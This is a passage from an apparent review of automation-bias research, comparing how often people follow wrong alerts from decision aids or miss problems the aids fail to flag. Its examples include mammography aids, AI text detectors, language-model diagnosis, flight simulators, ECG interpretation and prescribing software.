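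The aids' track records explain part of the difference. All of Alberdi and colleagues' readers with the aid had used the program in an earlier trial, in which it put false marks on most normal cases. In each set of 60 cases, fewer than a third of the marked cases had a mark on a cancer, while at least three quarters of the unmarked cases were normal. On Meyer's account of compliance and reliance, these readers had good reason to discount the marks and trust the absence of marks. In the new set, only 18 of the 27 unmarked cases were normal, but nobody told the readers that the program would miss more cancers than before.

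Few participants seem to have noticed that the program missed an unusual proportion of cancers. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought the proportion was the usual one. Five found the program's marks more useful than in the earlier trial because fewer were distracting.

Bernstein and colleagues' fake AI was right for 41 of the 49 images it labeled "Abnormal", so its alerts deserved much more trust. Agreeing with a false alert also only led to a recommendation for another scan, while rejecting a true one could leave a cancer undetected. Radiologists who weigh those outcomes will follow doubtful alerts more readily than doubtful normal results.

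The images also differed in difficulty. Even without AI, radiologists wanted a follow-up scan for about half of the normal images that the AI would later label "Abnormal", so these false labels could raise the error rate by at most 49 percentage points. Of the decisions that would otherwise have been right, the false "Abnormal" labels turned about 71% into errors (34.6 ÷ 48.6), and the false "Normal" labels about 31% (30.3 ÷ 97.3). This measure widens the gap between the two kinds of error here, but nearly closed it in the prescribing experiment. However, the false-alarm rate without AI is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 19% to 82%).

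The improvement in Chen's experiment is probably related to how the AI displayed its findings. It marked every area that it scored at least 10 out of 100 for suspicion, and showed the score. One normal mammogram had three marks, two with scores of 35 and one with a score of 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something on this mammogram for recall without the AI, but only two did with the AI. A reader who already suspected an area may have found a score of 35 reassuring.

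If so, many of these cases were not real opportunities for a commission error. The AI was counted as wrong because it marked a normal film, even though its low score was closer to the truth than the reader's own opinion. A higher display threshold would have removed some of the false alarms from the count without changing the AI's scores.

### Marks that change a reader's notes but not the decision

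In the 2004 experiment, false marks had no detectable effect on whether readers recalled women without cancer. But a recall decision covers the whole case, so it can hide changes in how readers judge individual areas. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008), in *CAD in mammography*, looked for such changes in the written reports from the earlier trial, in which 50 readers judged the same cases with and without the program. They recorded every area that a reader marked and how suspicious the reader considered it.

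The analysis covered 45 cancer cases that at least one reader had failed to recall.

| | Change in how often readers marked the area | Change in how often they rated it suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| False mark on a harmless area | +12.3 points | +4.9 points |
| Cancer without a correct mark | −4.7 points | −3.7 points |
| Cancer with a correct mark | +1.6 points | +2.0 points |

False marks therefore had a larger effect than missing marks, at least on what readers wrote down. Well under half of the increase in marked areas led to suspicion. Readers seem to have noted many of the falsely marked areas and then judged them harmless, as the program's designers intended.

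These results are compatible with the 2004 experiment. All the films in the 2008 analysis showed cancer, so a reader who wrongly suspected a harmless area might have recalled the woman anyway. The analysis also does not show how false marks affected normal cases, the only cases where a false mark can lead to an unnecessary recall.

In the trial, the aid had no significant effect on average accuracy, but in about 28% of decisions the same reader judged the same case differently with and without it. Some of those changes were probably responses to the aid's marks, and others ordinary inconsistency from one session to the next.

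### Experience and false alarms

Experience seems to protect readers against false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in weakened artery walls) in 20 brain scans, with and without AI. Some of the AI's findings were false. In one scan, for example, it marked a harmless variation in which an artery splits and rejoins.

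| Readers | Rated the scan unremarkable without AI | Rated it unremarkable with a false AI finding |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 readings | 7 of 30 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

When the AI reported a false finding, the share of scans rated at least slightly suspicious rose by 40 percentage points among inexperienced readers and 13 points among moderately experienced readers, but did not rise among very experienced readers. The three groups performed almost identically on these scans without AI, so lower skill alone does not explain the larger effect on inexperienced readers. They may have been less sure of their judgment and more willing to defer to the AI.

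With only nine readers, one unusually cautious or trusting reader could greatly affect a group's result. A rating slightly above "unremarkable" is also a smaller error than diagnosing an aneurysm.

Experience might protect readers less when an aid misses something than when it wrongly flags something, because knowing what is normal helps only after the reader has looked in the right place.

### How a missing mark leads to a missed cancer

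The natural explanation for a missed, unmarked cancer is that the reader stopped looking too soon. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) describes this and two other possibilities. In one, the reader sees a doubtful area but decides that it must be harmless because the program has not marked it. The program's instructions forbid this, because its marks are meant to draw attention and have no diagnostic value.

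In the third explanation, the reader becomes stricter about what counts as suspicious. A screening service can follow up only a limited number of women, so if the program's marks lead to extra recalls, readers have to require stronger evidence elsewhere. They might do this even if they don't trust the program.

Chen's group used eye-tracking cameras, which can help separate these explanations. On films with cancers the AI had missed, readers made about 6% fewer fixations per second when they had AI (0.44, down from 0.47), and each fixation was about 4% shorter (0.54 seconds, down from 0.56). Such small changes alone seem unlikely to have reduced the detection rate from 71% to 39%. But whether a reader looked at the cancer itself matters most, and an average over the whole film could hide a failure to do so.

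The pattern of recalls fits the explanation that readers became stricter about whom to recall. In the 2004 experiment, readers with the aid recalled fewer women in every category. In Chen's experiment, readers with AI recalled fewer women whose cancers the AI had missed and fewer healthy women whose films it had marked. Less searching could explain the drop among women with missed cancers, but it doesn't easily explain the drop among healthy women, because the marks showed readers exactly where to look.

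Stricter readers make more omission errors and fewer unnecessary recalls. This trade-off may be reasonable if it keeps a screening service within its capacity. In the 2004 experiment, readers with the aid recalled 6% of unmarked normal cases, and those without it recalled 12%. Because cancer is rare in routine screening, fewer unnecessary recalls would benefit many more women than missed cancers would harm, although each missed cancer does much more harm than an unnecessary recall.

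Telling readers to search the whole film would help if they were stopping early, but would do little if they had seen the cancer and judged it not suspicious enough. Researchers could find out which had happened by asking readers to mark every area they considered, including those they dismissed, and checking whether the missed cancers were among them.

### A score for the whole document

AI text detectors give a document a single score rather than marking one problem and missing another. Teachers who use them screen documents much as radiologists screen scans, but they usually have no equivalent of a biopsy or later scan to check the result against. In *Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing*, Du, Liu and Xian (2026) gave 214 university teachers the same Chinese student paper and a report from a fictitious detector. The report put the share of AI content at either 7%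 or 87%. For half of the teachers at each score, it also highlighted four ordinary sentences in red and suggested reviewing them.

| | 7%, no highlighting | 7%, highlighting | 87%, no highlighting | 87%, highlighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived likelihood of AI authorship or assistance (1–7) | 2.23 | 2.92 | 5.93 | 6.35 |
| Grade out of 100 | 73.3 | 71.9 | 60.6 | 51.6 |
| Intention to intervene (1–7) | 3.40 | 3.72 | 4.89 | 5.66 |

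The reports clearly influenced the teachers, but we can't calculate a rate for either error from these numbers. Du and colleagues wrote the paper for the experiment and did not define a correct answer about its authorship, so neither report was right or wrong. No group read the paper without a report, so we also can't tell which report changed the ratings more. If teachers would have given the paper an average authorship rating of 3 on their own, most of the gap would come from the high score making them suspicious, whereas if they would have rated it 5, most would come from the low score reassuring them.

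The teachers were not necessarily wrong to believe the detector about authorship, because they had no drafts, did not know the student and had no other way to check the score. Only 16 of them had used such a tool before, so few could judge from experience how often detectors are wrong.

The grades are better evidence of undue influence, because teachers could judge the writing themselves. Without highlighting, the average language rating for the same paper fell from 5.73 to 4.05 on a seven-point scale when the score was high. A teacher might reasonably give a student who used AI less credit for originality, but using AI does not make the sentences less fluent.

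Highlighting sentences in red lowered the paper's grade by 9 points when the detector's score was high (87%) and by 1.4 points, which was not statistically significant, when the score was low (7%). Teachers who already suspected the student may have read the red sentences as confirmation. These two scores were extreme, however, and teachers who receive a score of 40% may react much less.

### Suggested categories for mammograms

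Some aids suggest a conclusion rather than only marking an area. Radiologists classify mammograms on a standard scale called BI-RADS, whose categories 1 to 5 range from no finding to a finding that is very probably cancer. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists assigned categories to 50 mammograms while seeing suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

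The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists classified correctly:

| Experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to readers' accuracy when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced readers classified mammograms correctly more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they still misclassified more than half of them.

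The 60-point drop among inexperienced readers is larger than the harm done by wrong suggestions, because it compares them with right suggestions and so includes the help readers got from the right ones. If these readers would have classified 60% of the mammograms correctly on their own, a right suggestion added 20 points and a wrong one took away 40. If they would have classified 75% correctly, a right suggestion added 5 points and a wrong one took away 55. Only a round without suggestions could show which estimate is closer.

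The error rates are not quite conditional commission rates either, because a reader could reject a wrong suggestion and still choose another wrong BI-RADS category.

A suggested category that is too high resembles a false alarm because accepting it could lead to an unnecessary biopsy, while one that is too low can resemble a missed alert because accepting it could leave a cancer untreated. When the suggestion was too high, the average bias score was 4.0 for inexperienced readers, 2.4 for moderately experienced readers and 1.2 for very experienced readers. In the aneurysm experiment, false alarms also affected less experienced readers more. Neither result shows whether experience helps as much when the aid makes a cancer look harmless.

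### When one wrong answer is both errors

Suppose that an aid for emergency doctors gives the wrong diagnosis for 100 patients. It names a disease for 20 healthy patients, classifies 30 ill patients as healthy, and names the wrong disease for the other 50. The doctors accept half of the wrong diagnoses in each group.

| Patient's true condition | Aid's diagnosis | Wrong diagnoses accepted | Real disease missed | Disease wrongly diagnosed |
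|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | A disease | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Ill | Healthy | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Ill | A different disease | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Total | | 50 | 40 | 35 |

Classifying the errors by what the aid displayed gives 50 commission errors and no omission errors, because the doctors followed a wrong diagnosis every time. Classifying them by their consequences gives 40 missed diseases and 35 wrong diagnoses, with the 25 patients in the third group counted in both totals. The first method would make commission errors look like the only problem with this aid, even though missed diseases are the more common result.

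An aid that answers every case can produce no omission errors under the first method, so a high commission rate with such an aid is not evidence that people are generally more prone to commission errors than to omission errors.

The error rates in Bernstein and colleagues' experiment depend on the same choice. When errors are counted by consequence, as in the earlier table, the radiologists had an omission rate of 33% and a commission rate of 86%. But the AI had explicitly labeled the missed cancers "Normal". If following that label counts as a commission error, the experiment has 12 opportunities for commission and none for omission, and the same decisions give a combined commission rate of about 68%.

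Sorting all errors by consequence would also hide differences in how they happen. A doctor who sees no alert may never start looking for a disease, while one who accepts the wrong disease knows that the patient is ill but has stopped looking because there seems to be an explanation. The process-control operators who accepted a wrong diagnosis were in a similar position, since they already knew from an alarm that something was broken. A prompt to consider other causes might help people who have accepted a wrong diagnosis, but it would not help a doctor who has noticed no problem.

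With aids that only mark areas, a reader can make both errors on the same case and still appear to have decided correctly. The reader might miss a cancer that the program left unmarked, wrongly suspect a harmless area that it marked, and recall the woman. In the 2008 analysis, Alberdi and colleagues found that in about 13.5% of recall decisions for the cancer cases, the reader had not correctly identified the cancer. Standard scoring counts these decisions as successes, although the follow-up tests might focus on the wrong part of the breast.

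The program apparently did not increase the number of these lucky recalls, because there were 196 with it and 196 without it. Only 78 involved the same reader and the same case both with and without the program. The program may have caused some and prevented others, or the readers may have been inconsistent.

Studies of aids that name a diagnosis would be most informative if they reported separate results for healthy patients called ill, ill patients called healthy, and patients diagnosed with the wrong disease. Each group would need its own baseline without the aid.

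### Doctors with language models

A randomized trial described in *Augmentation or erosion?* tested how incorrect diagnostic suggestions from a language model affect physicians' reasoning. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI. One group saw suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors in half of the written cases, while the other group saw unaltered suggestions. The physicians who saw the errors reasoned less accurately.

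This trial shares two limitations with the mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues. It compared flawed advice with better advice, so it doesn't show how well the physicians would have done alone. A lower score for diagnostic reasoning also doesn't show whether a physician adopted a false diagnosis, overlooked the true one or did both. Bad advice clearly still affected the physicians after the course, but without an untrained group, the trial can't show whether the course helped.

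The physicians could also choose whether to consult the model. Physicians who never opened it could not follow its wrong advice. Including them lowers the measured effect, which may be realistic for a hospital where consulting the model is optional. A commission rate conditional on seeing the wrong advice would have to exclude them.

Doctors do not accept all of a language model's suggestions. In another randomized trial covered by the review, 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases with or without access to GPT-4, now an old model. Their median scores were 76% with it and 74% without it, which could easily be a chance difference. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians evidently failed to benefit from much of the information it could have provided, perhaps because they asked it the wrong questions or dismissed suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

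Given this result, the mammogram study may not reliably predict how often physicians make commission errors when they use language models. In that study, by Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists saw a suggested category with every case and could accept it immediately. A physician using a language model has to decide what to ask and then work out what to do with a long answer. Those extra steps may reduce the influence of both right and wrong advice.

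Suggested diagnoses are also harder to check. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that a radiologist can inspect a marked area quickly, whereas verifying a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. A doctor who checks the suggestion properly therefore saves no effort by using the aid.

Some of this deference may not be specific to computers. The review describes an experiment in which researchers gave physicians the same incorrect advice but attributed it to either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. Testing whether people are especially inclined to follow a machine requires a comparison with human advice, because a control group without an aid shows only how much harm the wrong advice does.

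## Experiments that change workload, checking cost or the form of advice

Pilots, prescribers and radiologists work under such different conditions that comparing them can't show why the balance between omission and commission errors differs. Experiments that change only one feature of a task give better evidence. In these experiments, people miss more of an automated system's silent failures when other tasks compete for their attention, which leads to omission errors. But when they can see that two sources conflict, they tend to follow the one that tells them to act, which favors commission errors.

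### Workload

When an aid gives no alert, nothing prompts people to look for problems, so this search is the easiest task to drop when they are busy. Extra work should therefore raise omission errors more than commission errors. This prediction is plausible but uncertain, because extra work could also raise commission errors. Following an alert without checking it is the quickest way to get back to other tasks.

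Monitoring experiments suggest that workload affects omission errors. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people monitor an automated system in a flight simulation while also tracking a target and managing fuel. The system sometimes failed to detect engine malfunctions. People caught far fewer of these failures when the system's reliability stayed constant than when it varied. When monitoring was their only task, they caught failures very efficiently either way.

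People with the variable system had just as much to do, so being busy was not enough to cause the misses. Workload seems to have mattered because it gave people a reason to stop watching a system that looked dependable. All the failures were silent, so the experiment provides no evidence about commission errors.

The prescribing experiment measured omission and commission errors, and longer drug lists did not increase either. The figures below, from Lyell and colleagues' analysis of logged look-ups in the drug reference, show whether students searched less when they had more to do.

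| | Three drugs | Eight drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Looked up the dangerous drug, no alerts | 51.7% | 42.5% |
| Looked up the dangerous drug, missed by the software | 17.5% | 13.3% |
| Looked up the safe drug, false alert | 53.4% | 44.1% |
| Omission error despite looking up the missed drug | 52.4% | 37.5% |
| Commission error despite looking up the flagged drug | 51.6% | 38.8% |

With a longer list, look-ups fell by 4 percentage points for the drug the software had missed and by 9 points for the drug it had wrongly flagged. In relative terms, the drop was larger for the missed drug (about 24%, compared with about 17%). None of these differences was statistically significant, so the data don't show that workload affects searching more than checking alerts.

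Students who looked up the relevant drug made fewer errors with the longer list, whereas overload would be expected to increase errors. The difference may be chance, or the students who kept checking through a long list may have been more careful. Across the six scenarios in this analysis, 34 of the 120 students opened the reference every time and 11 never opened it.

The kind of workload probably explains why the monitoring and prescribing experiments disagree. The joystick task competed for attention at the moment an event occurred, and participants could not go back to an event they had missed. In the prescribing scenarios, a longer list only added work, and the students had no time limit. They took a median of 5 minutes 25 seconds over the long scenarios, compared with 2 minutes 45 seconds over the short ones. A ward doctor interrupted by phone calls may be in a situation more like the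 joystick task.

In a 2018 paper on the same experiment, Lyell and colleagues compared the students' errors with their cognitive load, meaning the mental effort the task took. Students who made omission errors had experienced lower load than those who avoided them, although the researchers had expected high load to cause errors. Load did not differ between students who made commission errors and those who avoided them.

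The low load may be a result of not searching the list, since a student who never searches will find the task undemanding. The measure reflects how much effort students put in as well as how much the task required, so the result doesn't show that easy work causes omission errors.

This interpretation may also explain why commission errors showed no such pattern. Students had to examine several drugs to catch a danger the aid had missed, which takes noticeable effort, but only one to check a false alert. Nearly half of those who checked the false alert still believed it and made the error.

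### Putting both sources in plain view

In three studies with written scenarios, Skitka removed almost all the effort of checking. Students read the computer's report, the gauge readings and how often each source was right, so they had nothing to look up. If they still preferred the computer, they must have been discounting the other evidence. Otherwise, the commission errors in the flight task were more likely to come from failing to look.

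In the airplane scenario, the pilot hears a bang and smells smoke. The computer reports a fire in engine 1 and recommends shutting it off, but the gauges show that engine 1 is normal and engine 2 is failing. Students chose between the engines 18 times. The reliability of the computer and the gauges varied from 50% to 90%, and the nearest airport was close or far. Each choice scored +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges, so an average of zero means no overall preference. The other two scenarios, about a car and a nuclear plant, used the same scoring.

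| Scenario | Students | Average score | Choices that followed the computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 70 | 0.01 | 50.5% |
| Car | 69 | −0.01 | 49.5% |
| Nuclear plant | 61 | 0.04 | 52% |

Students showed no general preference for the computer. In the airplane scenario, most followed whichever source was more reliable, and the distance to the airport made no difference. Individual students did differ, however. Scores clustered around −0.33 and 0.33, which means that many students followed the computer in about a third of their choices and many others in about two thirds.

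Skitka concludes that people make commission errors because they cut their analysis short, and that they do not undervalue evidence they have seen. The studies support this for people who know that the sources conflict. Every student had to correctly state the computer's recommendation before choosing. But the AutoCAMS recall test showed that putting evidence on the screen helps only if people register it.

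#### The pull toward action

In the flight task, following the aid usually meant pressing a button, while following the gauges usually meant doing nothing. Students might have obeyed wrong directives because they preferred acting to doing nothing, regardless of where the directive came from. The airplane scenario could not test this explanation, since following either source meant shutting off an engine.

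The other two scenarios could. In the nuclear scenario, some students read that the computer had raised an alarm and recommended an emergency shutdown, while the gauges looked normal. The other students read that the gauges showed overheating, while the computer reported that everything was fine. A shutdown would cut off electricity to thousands of homes for hours.

| | Followed the computer | Followed the gauges |
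|---|---|---|
| Computer recommends shutdown, gauges normal | 68% | 32% |
| Gauges indicate overheating, computer reports no problem | 31% | 69% |

Students chose the shutdown about twice as often as they rejected it, whichever source recommended it. They therefore accepted the computer's alarm about twice as often as its all-clear, even with the same evidence in view. Accepting a false alarm would be a commission error, while accepting a false all-clear would mean missing a real problem. These figures are not error rates, because the scenario never settled which source was right. But they suggest one reason for the high commission rates in flight simulators, where following the wrong messages meant taking an action.

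These experiments also suggest that people seldom ignore a problem they have noticed just because the aid didn't flag it. If so, most omission errors happen because people don't look, or look but don't notice the problem.

The preference for acting on a warning depended on the possible consequences. In the car scenario, either the computer or the gauges reported that the engine was overheating and had no oil pressure. Drivers in a safe neighborhood tended to stop, even when the warning came from the less reliable source. In an unsafe neighborhood, this preference disappeared. In the nuclear plant scenario, the preference for action was stronger when overheating could release radioactivity.

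Reliability still affected how often students followed the car's computer. When the computer recommended stopping and was as reliable as the gauges, students stopped in roughly 59% to 66% of choices. When the computer was right only half the time and the gauges were right 90% of the time, students followed the computer in about 21% of choices.

Skitka calls this preference an action bias, but acting on the less reliable source can be sensible. Suppose a computer that is right 80% of the time reports overheating, and gauges that are right 90% of the time show none. If the two err independently and overheating is as likely as not beforehand, then

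chance of overheating = (0.8 × 0.1) ÷ (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 31%

A shutdown is then worthwhile if missing real overheating would be more than 2.25 times as bad as shutting down needlessly, and a release of radioactivity surely would be. If only 1 in 1,000 such situations involved overheating, missing it would have to be more than about 2,250 times as bad. The scenarios gave no such base rate, so they can't show whether the students were wrong to act. They do show that caution gives people an extra reason to act on a false alarm, but it usually gives them no extra reason to do nothing when an aid is silent.

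### Making an AI's answer easier to verify

Checking takes no effort in written scenarios, but in most real tasks it takes some, and the amount varies. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) varied this effort in five experiments with 731 participants. People had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some saw only the AI's answer, and others also saw an explanation.

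The explanations made people less likely to accept wrong answers when the maze was hard and the explanation made checking much easier than solving the maze. They helped little on an easy maze, because people could find the exit themselves. They also helped less when they were harder to use. Paying people more for correct answers reduced overreliance. The checking rule predicts all of these results, which count against the view that people follow wrong advice regardless of the effort and benefits of checking it.

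Explanations are unusually easy to check in a maze, because a proposed route either reaches the exit or runs into a wall. Explanations of a diagnosis or a legal judgment are rarely so easy to check, and an explanation that people can't check may only make the aid look more competent. For example, the red highlighting in the AI-detector reports swayed teachers without giving them any way to check who had written the paper.

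The AI in the maze task answered every time, so these experiments measured only commission errors. The same remedy would probably do little for omission errors, because an aid that misses a problem gives no answer to explain. A hospital that attached clear evidence to every drug alert could therefore lower its conditional commission rate without changing its omission rate. To reduce omissions, it would need to make problems with unflagged drugs easier to find, for example by showing a short summary of each drug's main dangers beside the order.

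### Descriptions and commands

An aid can describe a situation or tell the user what to do about it. A user who gets only a description still has to choose a response, which gives them another chance to notice that something doesn't fit. Aids that give commands might therefore produce more commission errors.

Ice on the wings and ice on the tailplane can both make an aircraft stall, but they require nearly opposite responses, so misidentifying the type is dangerous. In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (2001), Sarter and Schroeder had 27 pilots fly 20 simulated approaches with icing. Nine had no aid, nine had a display that identified the type of icing, and nine had a display that also recommended actions.

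Both displays improved the pilots' handling when the information was correct. With wrong information, pilots performed worse than those with no aid, and the drop was greater with commands. Wrong information also did more harm when the icing condition was unfamiliar. According to Manzey and colleagues, the main problem was that pilots followed the aid even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it.

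The comparison with unaided pilots makes this stronger evidence than a raw commission rate, but nine pilots per group is a small sample. McGuirl and Sarter later tested an icing aid in *Supporting trust calibration* (2006) and did not replicate the difference between descriptions and commands. They mainly studied whether pilots use an aid better when it continually displays its confidence level. Pilots who saw this information had fewer icing-related stalls. The display helped them judge the first term of the checking rule, the chance that the aid is wrong in the case at hand, which a single figure for overall reliability can't provide.

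An experiment using a military decision task supports the original result. In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (2007), Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman compared an aid that organized information with three aids that gave increasingly specific advice about which unit should engage a target. Accuracy fell from 89% to 70% when the advice was wrong. According to Manzey and colleagues' summary of the study, accuracy fell most when the aid recommended a single best choice.

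An accuracy of 70% with wrong advice means that people decided wrongly in 30% of those cases, so the conditional commission rate was at most 30%. Students in the NASA flight task followed 65% of wrong directives. Commands may make commission errors more likely, but the difference in commission rates between these two tasks is much larger than any effect of the form of advice that either experiment could show.

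Manzey and colleagues expected to find the same pattern in AutoCAMS. Their 42 aided operators used one of three versions:

- **Diagnosis only.** The operator planned and carried out the response.
- **Diagnosis and recommended actions.** The operator carried them out by hand.
- **Diagnosis, plan and execution.** The aid did everything once the operator confirmed.

The three versions did not differ reliably in how carefully operators checked or how often they followed the wrong diagnosis. However, operators who used the most automated version had more trouble when they had to return to manual control.

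This null result is weak evidence because each version had only about 14 operators. Even if 4 of 14 had followed the wrong diagnosis with one version and 9 of 14 with another, the difference wouldn't have been statistically significant (p ≈ 0.13). The task may also have blurred the distinction between describing and commanding. Each AutoCAMS fault has a matching repair on a menu, so operators had little left to decide once they had accepted a diagnosis.

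More automation can make people check more. Manzey and colleagues describe an earlier AutoCAMS experiment by Lorenz and others, in which the most automated aid carried out repairs unless the operator vetoed them. Its users spent more time checking the diagnosis than users of an aid that only recommended actions. However, the aid gave them a fixed interval to veto a repair, so they may have had more time to check than the other group.

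The experiments that compare descriptions with commands don't report a matching omission rate. They test how people respond to wrong output, and omission errors occur when the aid gives no output.

### Making people answer for their decisions

In the NASA flight task, students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more omission and commission errors. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) tested whether making people accountable would reduce these errors. The 181 participants were divided into groups that had to justify different aspects of their performance and one group that had to justify nothing. Both kinds of error fell when participants had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, but not when they had to answer for other goals, such as speed or tracking.

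Omission and commission errors both fell here, whereas training in the crew experiment reduced only commission errors. Expecting to defend every decision may have given people a reason to keep watching the gauges even when no directive appeared.

The effect of accountability depended on what people had to justify. This counts against the simplest version of the objection that accountability only makes people try harder. Extra effort improves almost any performance, so the experiment could then show nothing special about how people use automation. But people who had to justify their tracking also had a reason to try harder, and they presumably put that effort into the joystick.

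It is harder to rule out that accountability for accuracy just moved people's attention from the joystick to the gauges. To test this, researchers would need accountable and unaccountable groups without an aid. In the earlier flight experiment, unaided students missed only 3% of the critical events, so extra effort could hardly have improved on that. If the same were true here, most of the reduction in omission errors would have to come from undoing the aid's influence, even if people did this simply by trying harder. It is unclear whether they would keep up that effort through months of routine work.

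Results with professionals are less encouraging. In the cockpit study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, *Automation bias*, making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their errors. Only the pilots who reported feeling accountable made fewer errors. Pilots already answer to passengers, employers and regulators, so a researcher's request for an explanation may add very little. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, likewise found less bias among people who felt accountable. Feeling accountable may not be the cause, though, since careful people may both feel more accountable and make fewer errors.

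Accountability may matter more when an aid is often wrong. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was either 60% or 80% reliable. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but there was no such difference among students who were held accountable.

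Students could have made more errors with the worse aid without trusting it more, because it gave wrong advice more often. In 100 cases, the worse aid would give wrong advice 40 times and the better aid 20 times, so students who followed half of all wrong advice would make 20 errors with the worse aid and 10 with the better one. To make only 10 errors with the worse aid, accountable students would have to cut their conditional commission rate with it from 50% to 25%. That would be a substantial change in behavior if the errors came from following the aid. But students could also misidentify targets when the advice was right, and the error total combines attacks on friendly forces with failures to recognize enemies, so we can't tell from it which kind of mistake accountability prevented.

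## Evidence from incident reports and working systems

In the experiments, researchers decided how often the aid would fail. Records from hospitals, clinics and cockpits show how often real aids fail and how experienced people respond when a patient or a flight is at stake. But outside the laboratory, researchers rarely have a list of right answers. They can check an aid's alerts for wrong ones, but the problems it missed are among thousands of cases that nobody has rechecked. These records therefore give usable estimates of conditional commission rates and almost none of omission rates.

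### Wrong readings of atrial fibrillation

Electrocardiogram (ECG) machines record the heart's electrical activity, and most modern ones also suggest a diagnosis, which a doctor should then check. Atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke, is a convenient diagnosis to study because specialists can reread the ECG years later and the medical record usually shows what the doctor decided.

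Bogun, Anh and colleagues (2004), in *Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences*, retrieved 2,298 ECGs that software had read as atrial fibrillation. The software was wrong about 442 of them, which came from 382 patients. For 92 of those patients (24%), the doctor who had ordered the ECG did not correct the reading. Ninety patients then had unnecessary tests, and 39 received inappropriate treatment, such as drugs to control the heart's rhythm or prevent blood clots.

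Forty-three patients received a final diagnosis of paroxysmal atrial fibrillation, the form that comes and goes. A normal ECG at a later visit doesn't rule out that diagnosis, so the mistake could stay in a patient's record for years.

Two other studies allow a comparison. Lindow, Kron and colleagues (2019), in *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, examined six months of ECGs from Swedish primary care, including readings of atrial flutter, a related rhythm. They also cite the correction rate from *Erroneous computer electrocardiogram interpretation of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences*, a hospital study by Hwan Bae and colleagues.

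| | Setting | Positive readings that were wrong | Wrong readings that doctors accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bogun and colleagues | Hospital | 442 of 2,298 (19%) | 24% (92 of 382 patients) |
| Hwan Bae and colleagues | Hospital | 98 of 938 (10%) | 15% |
| Lindow and colleagues | Primary care | 89 of 988 (9%) | 47% (36 of 77) |

The doctors' skill is a more likely explanation for the differences in the last column than the software's reliability. The software's positive readings were wrong about equally often in the last two studies, yet the primary care doctors accepted three times as large a share of the errors. In nine of the Swedish cases, the doctor asked a cardiologist for a second opinion, and the cardiologist corrected the reading every time.

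None of these figures has a no-aid control, and some doctors would have mistaken the same irregular rhythms for atrial fibrillation without any prompting. Lindow and colleagues describe a randomized trial that suggests how common such unprompted errors could be. When the software was wrong, internal medicine residents read 48% of ECGs correctly with its interpretation and 57% without it. Their error rate with the software was therefore 52%, only 9 percentage points higher than without it. The trial covered ECG diagnoses in general, so the difference for atrial fibrillation could be larger or smaller.

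Known commission errors were much less common among all patients than the conditional rate might suggest. The 36 in the Swedish study came from a region where 13,011 patients had an ECG during those months, or about 3 errors per thousand patients. Twelve patients started unnecessary anti-clotting treatment, which can cause dangerous bleeding, although the researchers found no major bleeds in their records.

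### Atrial fibrillation that the software missed

Bogun's and Lindow's groups both selected ECGs on which the software had reported an abnormal rhythm, so they could not find omission errors. Nobody reread the ECGs of the roughly 12,000 other Swedish patients.

In the study by Hwan Bae and colleagues, two cardiologists reread all 10,279 ECGs. They found that the software had falsely reported atrial fibrillation in 98 cases and missed it in 119, reading it as another rhythm. Opportunities for omission errors were slightly more common than opportunities for commission errors, at least if errors are classified by their consequence.

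The missed cases were much harder to find than the false readings. A doctor would have had to check about 10 readings of atrial fibrillation to find one that was false, but about 78 other readings to find one missed case. If doctors accepted 15% of the false readings, they made about 15 commission errors. They would have made as many omission errors by overlooking one in eight of the missed cases.

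The balance between opportunities for omission and commission errors also depends on the condition. *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation* reports that software falsely detects faults in the heart's electrical conduction more often than it misses them. It also mentions a proposal for doctors to read only the ECGs that the software classifies as abnormal. This would save time, but the conditional omission rate for abnormalities on ECGs classified as normal would be 100%, however skilled the doctors were.

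### Dangerous prescriptions that draw no alert

Hospitals can test prescribing software with invented patients to measure how often it fails to warn of a danger. In a British tool for this, called ePRaSE, hospital staff enter the patients into a test version of their own system, try to prescribe something dangerous and record how the software responds.

*How safe are electronic prescribing systems?* (Heed, 2025) analyzed results from 45 English hospitals that completed the assessment between October 2022 and January 2023. On average, the software gave a warning that matched the level of risk in 49.9% of scenarios. The other half includes excessive warnings as well as missing or too weak ones, so it is not a miss rate. Hospitals' scores ranged from 20% to 73%, and the lowest-scoring hospital's software did nothing to reduce the risk in 69% of scenarios.

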